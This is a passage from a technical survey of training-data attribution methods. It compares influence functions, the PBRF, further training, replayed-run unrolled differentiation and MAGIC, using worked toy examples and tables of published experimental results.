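−ε/(1 − 2ε) = −(ε + 2ε² + 4ε³ + …)

The influence function keeps only the linear term, −ε. At ε = 0.05, a tenth of full removal, the PBRF gives −0.056 and the influence function gives a close −0.05. As ε approaches ½, the PBRF goes to minus infinity, while the influence function reaches only −0.5. A method can therefore estimate the response well for small ε and still give a meaningless answer for full removal.

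Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) note in *Steering by Influence* that the score reduces to plain gradient similarity as λ becomes very large, because λI dominates G. In that limit, the estimate is the same as for one gradient step with a learning rate of 1/λ. One gradient step and the PBRF are in this sense two ends of a range, with damping controlling how much the rest of the data matters.

### Further training

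Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a target that keeps the ordinary training loss. They had in mind analysts who have a model's final weights but cannot repeat its training. The analyst trains onward from those weights twice, once on the full dataset D and once on D without z, and takes the difference:

a(z) = E[m(θ(D∖z, ξ)) − m(θ(D, ξ))]

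Here θ(S, ξ) stands for the weights reached by further training on dataset S, starting from θ̂, with random seed ξ. E is the average over seeds.

If the model was undertrained, both runs improve it, and the subtraction cancels the improvement they share, which would otherwise distort the result as it does in warm-start retraining. In the example, further training to convergence on both training examples ends at (1, 1), where the prediction is 2. Without B, it ends at (1, 0.6), where the prediction is 1.6. The difference is −0.4. Warm-start retraining gave +0.1 because it measures the change from the original model's prediction, which was 1.5.

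Both runs start from the same weights, so the seed mainly determines the order in which the examples appear. Wei and colleagues treat this order as a nuisance and average over seeds to remove its effect. Bae and colleagues had already considered a similar comparison of two continued runs, but without this averaging. The example involves no averaging because each step uses all the data.

In their experiments, Wei and colleagues kept the full dataset instead of deleting z, and subtracted a small multiple of the loss on z from the loss on every batch, so that z's contributions roughly cancelled over a full pass through the data. They suggest that this also reduces noise, since the result no longer depends on which batch would have contained z.

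They also changed the subtraction in their main experiments, because on some datasets subtracting the full-data run left a bias that varied from one pass to the next. Instead, they subtracted the average result over all the leave-one-out runs. This makes examples easier to compare with one another, but it changes what a score means. In our example, further training without A ends at (1.15, 0.85) and the prediction is 2, the same as with both examples, so A's effect is 0 and B's is −0.4. If we subtract the average of 2 and 1.6 instead, A scores +0.2 and B scores −0.2. The gap between them is unchanged, but A now appears to have an effect.

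Further training has a first-order approximation too, and away from convergence it differs from the usual influence function. Wei and colleagues derive

ε(H + λI)⁻¹(∇L(z, θ̂) + ∇²L(z, θ̂)d)

for the change in the weights. H is the Hessian of the training objective, ∇²L(z, θ̂) is the Hessian of the loss on z alone, and d is the predicted movement from extra training on all the data. The added term allows for the fact that the gradient of z will change as training continues. With λ = 1 in the example, the predicted extra training raises the prediction for B from 1.5 to about 1.75, which roughly halves B's error. The estimated effect of removing B falls from −0.23 to −0.12.

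Existing methods omit this term, as do Wei and colleagues in their main comparisons. The PBRF has no such term, because re-optimising with ε = 0 leaves the weights unchanged. The usual formula is therefore the exact slope of the PBRF, but for further training it lacks a term unless the model has converged.

Even the complete formula can miss the effect of removal. With no damping, it predicts zero change in the example. This is the correct slope, because training to convergence ends at (1, 1) as long as B has any weight. The whole change of −0.4 occurs when B's weight reaches zero, so a derivative taken at B's original weight does not include it.

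### Similar effects from different models

The table gives the weights used to compute each result for the model that stopped after one step. The change in the prediction is always the prediction after removal minus the prediction with the comparison weights.

| Target or estimate | Weights after removing B | Comparison weights | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch, one step | (0.3, 0) | (0.9, 0.6) | 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2 |
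| One gradient step, η = 0.6 | (0.93, 0.6) | (1.08, 0.75) | 1.53 − 1.83 = −0.3 |
| Warm start, to convergence | (1, 0.6) | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.6 − 1.5 = +0.1 |
| Further training, to convergence | (1, 0.6) | (1, 1) | 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 |
| PBRF, λ = 1 | (0.73, 0.35) | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.08 − 1.5 = −0.42 |
| Influence function, no damping | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.6) | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Influence function, λ = 1 | (0.81, 0.46) | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.27 − 1.5 = −0.23 |

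Further training and the PBRF give almost the same effect, but the resulting models are very different. After further training without B, the model predicts A's label exactly. At the PBRF weights, the prediction for A has fallen from 0.9 to 0.73, further from its label of 1. A developer who deleted B and continued ordinary training on A alone from θ̂ would never reach these weights. They show how the trained model responds when we push it away from B.

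Wei and colleagues raise a related objection to the PBRF, describing its objective as non-standard and tailored to be closer to influence functions, whereas further training uses the ordinary loss. The objection has some merit, since a method will look accurate if we define the target to suit it. But using the ordinary loss requires a second training run to cancel the effect of extra training, and the comparison is then between two new models, neither of which is the one the developer started with.

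### Damping and the amount of training

None of these definitions is complete until someone chooses how far the weights may move. For the PBRF and the influence function, the choice is the damping strength. In the example it matters a great deal:

| Damping λ | PBRF | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite value | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | −2.92 | −0.43 |
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

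The PBRF therefore closely matched the effect of further training because λ was set to 1. With λ = 0.1, the PBRF would be about seven times as large as that effect. The example exaggerates the problem because B alone determines one of the weights. If many other training examples constrained the same direction, a small λ would hardly matter. Damping has the most effect in flat directions, so it can change the ranking of training examples as well as the size of their scores.

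The data don't determine the right value of λ. Bae and colleagues used 0.001 in most of their experiments. Wei and colleagues used 0.01 for the two influence-function methods where they set damping directly, because it matched further training more closely, and they found that the match kept improving as λ increased. Choosing λ this way makes sense if further training is the target, but it can't identify the right PBRF, because each λ defines a different one.

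For further training, the corresponding choice is how long to train. In the example, with a learning rate of 0.6, the effect of removing B is −0.30 after one step, −0.36 after two and −0.40 at convergence. The one-step effect is the one-gradient-step target, which is therefore the shortest possible version of further training. The result also depends on the optimiser and its learning rate. Wei and colleagues mostly reused the original optimiser at a tenth of its learning rate. They trained the smallest models for up to 500 passes through the data, but a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT for only one.

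The two choices are closely related. Bae and colleagues observe that, for quadratic objectives, stopping early has much the same effect as penalising distance from the starting point. Stronger damping therefore resembles a shorter run of further training.

Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training to use. The effect of one example may be too small to measure after too little training, while too much may produce a result that is no longer specific to the model under study. They suggest that the limit could be set partly by the point where first- and second-order approximations stop matching the effects of further training. This would give "local" a definite meaning, but it would also make the target depend on the methods meant to estimate it, which is close to their own complaint about the PBRF.

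## Replaying one training run without an example

Another target is the result of replaying the original training run from the same initial weights, with the same batches in the same order, leaving out only the example under study. This replay concerns one particular model, as the local response does, so differences between random seeds do not obscure the comparison. It also includes all of the example's effects over the course of training, as retraining from scratch does.

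The result depends on when the example appears. We can see this in the earlier problem of estimating a mean from 1, 2 and 6, starting at θ = 0, if we process one data point at a time with a learning rate of 0.5. Each step then moves θ halfway to the current data point. In the order 6, 1, 2, θ moves to 3, then to 2, and stays at 2. If we skip the 6, θ ends at 1.25, so the effect of removal is −0.75. In the order 1, 2, 6, θ ends at 3.625, and skipping the 6 again leaves it at 1.25, so the effect is −2.375, more than three times as large.

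Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define trajectory-specific leave-one-out as the effect of omitting an example z from the one step that used it:

m(θ′_T) − m(θ_T)

Here θ_T stands for the weights after all T steps of the original run, and θ′_T for the final weights of the run that omitted z. An influence function cannot capture the effect of when an example appears in training, because its formula uses only the final weights. Two identical copies of an example therefore get the same score wherever they appear.

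Deleting z from the dataset means omitting it from every batch that contained it. If training passes over the data several times, this is different from omitting z from one step. Large language models often see each example only once, and then the two are the same. Wang and colleagues leave z's place in the batch empty, so the batch has one term fewer and the other terms keep their weight. If the later examples moved up to fill the gap, every later batch would change, and the comparison would mix the effect of z with the effect of a new data order.

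### Following the response through training

Replaying the run for every example would cost as much as leave-one-out retraining. Unrolled differentiation instead treats the whole run as one long formula and differentiates it. Let ε be the fraction of z's weight that we take away, so that ε = 0 is the original run and ε = 1 omits z completely. The response r_t is the rate at which the weights after t steps change with ε, starting from ε = 0. Both runs have the same initial weights, so r₀ = 0. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step subtracts the learning rate times the average gradient of a batch, the chain rule gives

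r_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t) r_t + (η_t/b) ∇L(z, θ_t)

where η_t is the learning rate, b is the number of examples in the batch, and H_t is the Hessian of the batch's average loss. The last term applies only when the batch contains z, and it gives the immediate effect of weakening z's gradient. The first term carries earlier effects forward. It shrinks them in directions where the loss curves upwards, because the later examples pull the weights back, and enlarges them where the loss curves downwards. The predicted effect of removal on a measurement is ∇m(θ_T)ᵀ r_T.

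In the order 6, 1, 2, the gradient of the loss on 6 is −6 at the start, so the response after one step is 0.5 × (−6) = −3. The curvature is 1, so each later step multiplies the response by 1 − 0.5, giving −1.5 and then −0.75. This equals the effect of skipping the 6 because the loss is quadratic and the 6 appears only once. With two passes in the same order, the recursion gives −0.59 and a replayed run gives −0.69. Skipping the 6 in the first pass changes the gradient removed by skipping it in the second, and a first-order estimate does not include this interaction.

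Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced this kind of estimate in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* to find training examples worth deleting. They retraced the steps of SGD through the intermediate models, and they improved image classifiers by deleting the examples that their method suggested.

We can run the calculation forwards or backwards. In the forward direction, we update the response alongside the weights, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues do. Memory use does not grow with the length of training, but we have to compute a separate response for each training example. In the backward direction, we start from the gradient of one measurement at the final weights and pass it back through the training steps. One backward pass gives the effect of every training example on that measurement, but it requires the weights from every step.

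The recursion also shows how training examples interact. Wang and colleagues imagine an early document about quantum computing that loses influence if many similar documents follow, because the model could learn the same things from them.

They used an efficient version of the estimate to track influence while Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large collection of text. The average influence of batches was high very briefly at the start, low for much longer, and then gradually rose again. Selecting better data only during the first phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half the improvement of selecting it throughout. This supports the estimates indirectly, since it does not compare them with replayed runs for individual examples.

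### Dividing the run into segments

Exact unrolling was long impractical for all but small networks. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) wrote that the largest example they knew of had 300,000 weights. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. It needs only a few saved models (six in their experiments) instead of one for every step.

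Consider a segment of K steps with learning rate η, and a direction in which the curvature is σ. An influence function would multiply z's gradient in that direction by 1/σ. SOURCE multiplies it by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

In steep directions this factor is close to 1/σ. In flat directions it approaches ηK, because training has not lasted long enough for the curvature to limit the movement. The factor in a damped influence function, 1/(σ + λ), behaves similarly if λ = 1/(ηK). For example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, λ is 0.1. At σ = 1 the training factor is 1.00 and the damped factor is 0.91, and at σ = 0.01 they are 9.5 and 9.1.

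A damped influence function is therefore roughly SOURCE with a single segment. The damping strength λ, which the definition of the PBRF does not specify, can then be derived from the learning rate and the length of training. With several segments, each later segment multiplies the earlier response by e^(−ηKσ), so the effects of early examples fade in steep directions and persist in flat ones.

SOURCE estimates the average effect of a removal over random selections of batches, with the initial weights fixed, rather than the effect on a single replayed run. Its developers chose the average because they thought the effect on one run could be "noisy and idiosyncratic". In their tests, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples more accurately than earlier methods did, especially for models that had not converged or that went through several stages of training.

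### MAGIC: the exact derivative

Ilyas and Engstrom removed the need for such approximations with MAGIC, which computes the exact derivative of a measurement with respect to each training example's weight, through the whole training run. MAGIC still predicts the effect of removing an example by linear extrapolation from this derivative.

The backward pass needs the state of training at every step, in reverse order, and saving all of these states takes too much space. MAGIC relies on an algorithm called REPLAY, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, developed to solve this problem:

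1. Divide the run into k segments and save only the state at the start of each.
2. Rerun the last segment from its saved state, divide it into k smaller segments, and save the start of each of these.
3. Repeat until k consecutive steps are in memory.
4. Take the backward pass through those steps, delete them, and rebuild the stretch before them in the same way.

For a run of T steps, the algorithm needs as much computation as 1 + log_k T training runs and storage proportional to k log_k T. With 1,024 steps and k = 32, it needs three training runs and on the order of 64 saved states instead of 1,024. It works only if training is deterministic, because each rerun has to reproduce the original weights.

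To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same initial weights and data order, and compared the resulting losses with the predictions. They used the linear datamodelling score to measure agreement. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 with 1% of the images removed, while existing methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions also had the right absolute size, while the other methods' predictions were wrong by orders of magnitude until Ilyas and Engstrom rescaled them.

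These tests favour MAGIC in one respect, because neither of the methods it was compared with is designed to predict the result of replaying a single run. TRAK, which typically averages over several models, is meant to predict the average result of retraining. The other method, an influence function with an approximate curvature matrix known as EK-FAC, approximates the PBRF when damped. Their low scores show that they are poor substitutes for replaying this run, but are weaker evidence of how well they estimate their own targets. The Gemma result also covers only fine-tuning from pretrained weights.

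MAGIC's scores fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the training data, up to 20% of it. They attribute the drop to curvature, meaning that the true outcome departs further from a straight line as the data weights move away from the full dataset.

### Why training has to be smooth

A derivative is useful only if it predicts the effect of a larger change. Suppose that reducing an example's weight slightly raises a loss from 0.500 to 0.510. If training is smooth, doubling the reduction should raise the loss to about 0.520. If the loss is 0.480 instead, the first result is of very little use for predicting the effect of removing the example altogether.

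Standard training is often not smooth in this sense. Engstrom and colleagues found that its derivatives were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimising the training setup. They measure smoothness by running training three times, with data weights w, w + hv and w + 2hv, where v is a direction of change and h is a small number. If f is the measurement, their score is

|f(w + 2hv) − 2f(w + hv) + f(w)| / h²

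A score of zero means the three results lie on a straight line. In the example above, the outcome of 0.520 gives a score of zero, and 0.480 gives 0.04/h².

Developers can often modify a training procedure to make it smooth, but finding the right changes can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest a simpler approach, training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting weights as the starting point. However, MAGIC then attributes nothing to the data from those first steps.

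The target does not require smoothness, because anyone can replay a deterministic run without an example and record what happens. But Ilyas and Engstrom argue that when a run isn't smooth, no method that adds up scores for individual examples can predict the outcome well, which rules out almost all known attribution methods.

### Cost and sources of error

For one measurement, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10 it took 15 minutes, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every measurement, so explaining the losses on 500 test images takes 500 passes. It therefore suits applications with a single overall measurement. *GUILD* (2026), for example, uses it to guide data collection for robots by estimating how much each recorded demonstration contributes to the robot's performance in its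 intended setting.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of passes. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can find the influence of the training data on any weighted sum of measurements. They choose a limited number of sums and estimate the individual influences from the results, with an extra forward pass for each sum. They give two methods for choosing the sums. MAGE chooses them to recover the influence scores as accurately as possible overall, so test examples with large scores dominate. SPELL gives every test example equal importance, as the linear datamodelling score does.

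They tested both with 500 measurements and 1% of the data removed. MAGIC, with all 500 passes, scored 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for a language model fine-tuned on short stories. SPELL scored 0.45 and 0.55 with 100 passes, about half of MAGIC's scores but higher than any other practical method they tried. On CIFAR-10, MAGE estimated the true influence scores much more accurately than SPELL, with a relative error of 0.16 against 0.78, but its datamodelling score was only 0.34.

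The formula can also be inaccurate because it describes the wrong training procedure. Most methods based on the training path assume SGD, but developers usually train modern models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each weight separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a recursion for AdamW and compared the SGD and AdamW versions with the measured effects of omitting single examples. The table gives rank correlations for some of their models, all trained with AdamW.

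| Model | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instruction data | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instruction data | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

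Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered at least as much for some models. Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. Each step adds a small error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate until the end of the run, so estimates were worst for examples that appeared early. Rounding and other hardware effects, which can make otherwise identical runs differ, contributed relatively little.

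Wang and colleagues had proved that the approximation error need not grow with the number of steps. Their result is compatible with these findings because it assumes that longer runs use lower learning rates, with the maximum falling in proportion to 1/√T. The low correlations also do not contradict MAGIC's high scores, because Ilyas and Engstrom removed hundreds of CIFAR-10 images at a time from a run they had made smooth, whereas Deng and colleagues omitted one example from one step.

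### Is a fixed seed arbitrary?

Ilyas and Engstrom defend replaying a single run by arguing that people often want to know how an example affected "this specific model". With the seed fixed, the irreducible error is zero, so a method could in principle predict the outcome perfectly. They add that a method that predicts individual runs can also predict the average, by averaging its predictions over several seeds, but individual runs can't be recovered from the average alone.

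One objection is that the seed is arbitrary. That is a good reason to average over seeds when choosing data for future models, but the objection is weaker when the question is about an existing model, because its particular seed helped produce it.

A more serious difficulty is that training may amplify any small change, so that a replayed run ends with different weights mainly because it was disturbed, whatever the example contained. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, tested this by training 32 copies of the 124-million-weight GPT-2 from scratch on web text, with four versions of the run for each of eight seeds. One version, the twin, used the original data. The other three each replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a passage about a real person, a passage about an invented person, or random characters, inside the same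 surrounding text. Runs with the same seed had bit-for-bit identical weights until that step.

Ten steps after the change, the training losses of a run and its twin differed by less than 0.0001 on average. By about step 300 the difference had risen more than a hundredfold, to around 0.01, and then it slowly declined to about 0.0015 by the end. The final weights of a changed run and its twin were 44% as far apart as those of two runs with different seeds. This distance was almost the same for all three texts, including the random characters, so it gave almost no information about what the model had trained on.

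The models' behaviour changed much less than their weights. Speck and Shepard moved in a straight line from one model's weights to another's and measured how far the loss rose above the level expected from the two ends. A large rise, called a barrier, suggests that training reached separate regions of low loss. The barrier between a changed run and its twin was only 3% as high as between runs with different seeds, so a single example had moved the weights a long way but within nearly the same region.

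The models learned the passages at first. Fifty steps after the change, models trained on either of the two fluent passages predicted it better than models trained on the other, by about 0.04 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss), and this held for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference. They would probably have detected the early effect for the invented person if it had persisted at full size, but the final measurements for the real person were too noisy to establish whether they would have detected it there.

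At the end of training, models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never read, more than the early effect of reading it. Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift common to all the changed runs. An analyst who compared only one changed run with its twin could therefore credit a passage with a change that other text in the same row would also have caused. Comparing runs with different replacement texts avoids this error, but it changes the counterfactual from removing the example to replacing it.

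The experiment covered one model size, one pair of fluent passages and one point in training, when the learning rate had just reached its peak. The simple remedy for non-smooth training leaves out the first few hundred steps, which include that point. Disturbances may grow less in fine-tuning, which starts from trained weights and usually uses lower learning rates.

### When the derivative becomes an influence function

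The recursion for the response leads back to the local response. Averaged over random batches, one step of SGD changes the response by

η(∇L(z, θ)/N − H r)

where H is now the Hessian of the full training objective. If the weights have settled at a minimum, the response stops changing when H r = ∇L(z, θ)/N. When H has an inverse, this gives r = (1/N) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), which is the influence function's prediction for complete removal. In the mean example, this is the shift from 3 to 2.

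In a flat direction H has no effect, so nothing pulls the response back. It keeps whatever value it acquired earlier in training, and this can depend on the whole path of the weights. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, if the weights converge to local minima, the unrolled response approaches an influence function plus a component along the flat directions. The influence function here inverts the curvature only in directions where it isn't zero. The theorem applies to plain SGD with independently drawn batches and makes six assumptions:

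- The Hessian of the training objective and the gradient of the loss on z are bounded, and they change at a limited rate as the weights move.
- The learning rates shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite. Rates proportional to 1/t meet both conditions.
- The weights and the response never grow without limit.
- At each minimum, the gradient of the loss on z has no component in a flat direction. Otherwise each appearance of z would push the response further in that direction.
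- Curvature at the minima is either exactly zero or above some fixed positive value, which keeps the influence function bounded.
- Near the minima, an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps converges quickly enough from every starting point.

These conditions are much weaker than strong convexity because they allow the loss to have many minima. For generalised linear models such as logistic regression, the flat component is zero throughout training, so the response converges to the influence function alone.

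Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the theorem on a neural network trained on UCI Concrete, a dataset of concrete strength. Late in training, the changes predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions had a correlation of about 90%. They agreed more closely at lower learning rates, as the theory implies. The flat component made little difference because the measurements hardly changed along flat directions. This is evidence that the two estimates agree with each other on a small network, but a separate comparison is needed to show whether either one matches a replayed run.

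A companion theorem treats the final weights as a random draw from a Boltzmann distribution instead of following the training path. In this distribution, the probability of a set of weights is proportional to e^(−β × loss), so as β grows, the probability concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss. Training with suitable added noise leads to this distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ask how to shift each draw so that the distribution for the full dataset becomes the distribution with z slightly downweighted. In the limit of large β, the influence function gives the small shift that comes closest to doing this, as judged by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

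This result assumes, among other things, that the loss on z is the same at every global minimum. If it varied, downweighting z would favour some minima over others, and small shifts could not move probability between distant ones. The theorem supports using influence functions to predict a change in the distribution of models, but it doesn't show what would have happened in a particular run.

Neither theorem covers a model whose training stopped early. A language model trained on a single pass through its data may be far from any minimum, and its response then still depends on when each example appeared. The first theorem's conclusion also fails if the weights converge to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in some direction. The response can then grow without limit, because even a tiny change to the data may lead the weights somewhere else.

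Both results also concern small changes in an example's weight, and removing the example completely can have a very different effect. In the earlier two-weight model, each training example alone determines one of the weights. Training starts at (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.6 and uses both examples at every step. The table compares how removing the second example changes the second weight, as predicted from the derivative, with the change found by replaying the run without that example.

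| Training steps | Prediction from the derivative | Replayed run without the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 5 | −0.36 | −0.83 |
| 20 | −0.01 | −1.00 |

As training continues, the change comes only when the example's weight is close to zero, so the derivative approaches zero, which is the influence function's answer. MAGIC's high scores do not rule out such failures in larger models. The tests remove a random 1% of a dataset, which usually leaves similar examples in place, so they provide little evidence about an example that has no substitute.

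## What experiments show about the gap between the targets

In the small models above, different targets can lead to opposite conclusions about the same example. Experiments on larger networks show how much this matters in practice, although the early ones seemed to show instead that influence functions work badly in deep learning. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining for a range of networks, mostly using the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in the loss on one test example.

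The smallest networks classified the 150 flowers in the Iris dataset. The correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 for the same network without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15 for both test images.

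### What the early experiments treated as the truth

Following Koh and Liang, Basu and colleagues removed an example and continued training these networks from the trained weights, rather than retraining them from scratch. On Iris they trained for 7,500 steps after an original 60,000. For most of the image classifiers they used 6% of the original number of steps, and on ImageNet two more passes through the data. Koh and Liang's early success with a small convolutional network and most of these later failures therefore concern the same target, warm-start retraining.

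Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained weights gave similar weights, and that the influence estimates correlated about equally well with either. They therefore treated the warm start as a substitute that takes less compute. Later experiments on other networks found large differences between the two kinds of retraining.

Another problem was that training had not finished. Koh and Liang's network had not converged after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The problem was severe on ImageNet. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more passes without removing any examples, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one of the 1.2 million training images would probably change either loss by much less, so the low ImageNet correlations are weak evidence against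 influence functions. Basu and colleagues call the retraining results noisy and suggest removing groups of examples instead of single ones.

The choice of examples also affected the results. Basu and colleagues usually retrained only for the examples with the highest influence scores, 40 for most image classifiers. When they chose digits from around the 30th percentile of scores, the correlations fell significantly. Even for the most influential digits, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. A high correlation in these experiments therefore shows only that influence functions can rank the examples with the largest predicted effects, not a typical set.

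Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. On larger image classifiers, they too found that the correlation fell sharply, but they suspected that the problem lay in the retraining used as a check. In a small network trained on digits, the test loss jumped abruptly during retraining, which they took as a sign that the weights had left the minimum where training had ended. If so, warm-start retraining isn't always local, even though it starts from the trained weights.

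### Five parts of the discrepancy

To study the disagreement between retraining from scratch and the output of an influence function, Bae and colleagues placed four intermediate results between them, so that each step changes only one thing. The table shows these steps for the earlier model, which had two training examples, A and B, and stopped after one training step. We remove B, run every optimisation to convergence with damping of 1, and record the prediction at B's inputs.

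| Step | Prediction | Part of the discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | 1.00 | |
| Start from the trained weights instead | 1.60 | Warm-start gap: 0.60 |
| Add a penalty on moving away from those weights | 1.53 | Proximity gap: 0.07 |
| Replace the training loss with the Bregman term, which gives the PBRF | 1.08 | Non-convergence gap: 0.45 |
| Replace the PBRF with its first-order approximation | 1.27 | Linearisation error: 0.19 |
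| Compute the approximation with a practical solver | 1.27 | Solver error: 0 |

The solver error is zero here because the model is small enough to solve exactly. Bae and colleagues use "gap" when a step changes the target and "error" when it makes the estimate less accurate.

The five parts add up to 1.31, but the influence function's estimate differs from the retraining result by only 0.27, because some steps raise the prediction and others lower it. The sum is an upper limit on the total discrepancy.

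Bae and colleagues measured the five parts for eight types of model, from logistic regression to a small transformer language model. For each trained model, they deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. Retraining from scratch started from the original initial weights and followed the original batch order for the length of the original run, then continued for half as long again. The runs from the trained weights lasted half as long as the original run, so both kinds of model had the same total training. They compared two networks by the average distance between their outputs on the training inputs.

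| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, images of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
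| AlexNet, digits | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The models' outputs have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. For every neural network, the three gaps together are far larger than the two errors. Even for the transformer, which has the largest errors, the gaps add up to about 150 and the errors to about 8. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the difference between the targets, and very little from the influence function's error in estimating its own target.

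The largest gap differs between models. For AlexNet, an image classifier, the warm-start gap accounts for nearly all of the discrepancy. The other parts are tiny, which suggests that training had almost finished and that continuing it without one example hardly changed the model. The non-convergence gap is the largest for the transformer, which Bae and colleagues trained for only ten passes because it soon began to overfit.

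The warm-start gap probably overstates the effect of the deleted examples themselves, because it is a distance between single models, with no baseline from pairs of runs with nothing deleted. Speck and Shepard's experiment with replaced text showed that a small disturbance early in training can move the final weights a long way, whatever the example contains. Such a disturbance may account for some of the 13.4 distance for AlexNet.

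Bae and colleagues then varied the training conditions for a network that classified digits:

- Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had found.
- Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap.
- Stronger weight decay reduced all five parts, because it makes the training objective behave more like a strongly convex one.
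- Stronger damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap. An estimate can therefore become more accurate for its own target while that target moves further from ordinary retraining.
- Removing more of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and also widened the warm-start gap.

The linearisation errors in the table are small partly because each deletion removed one example out of thousands. In the two-example model, where B supplied much of the curvature, the linearisation error was 0.19.

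### How well the estimates match each target

Bae and colleagues also compared an influence function's predictions of the change in test loss with the changes under three targets, because distances between outputs don't show whether the function ranks examples correctly. The table gives their results for digits, with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation first and the rank correlation second.

| Model | PBRF | Warm-start retraining | Retraining from scratch |
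|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

With only 20 deletions, the correlation between two unrelated lists of effects would often be at least 0.3 in absolute value, and it would exceed 0.44 about one time in twenty. Most of the correlations for the two kinds of retraining are therefore compatible with no relationship, while those for the PBRF are clearly not.

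One or two extreme deletions probably produced the −0.55 for the small network, since the rank correlation is 0.01. The negative figure therefore does not mean that influence functions rank examples backwards. Elsewhere in their paper, Bae and colleagues report −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison, with almost the same results for the other two targets.

These warm-start correlations are much lower than some that Basu and colleagues reported. For LeNet, a small image classifier, they found a Pearson correlation of 0.83 on digits, compared with 0.32 here. The choice of examples may explain much of the difference, since Basu and colleagues used the 40 examples with the highest scores and the test image with the highest loss, whereas Bae and colleagues chose both at random. The effect of removing a typical example may be too small to distinguish from the other differences between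 two training runs. We would therefore also expect near-zero correlations with retraining from scratch if that target were merely noisy, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue.

### Is the agreement with the PBRF circular?

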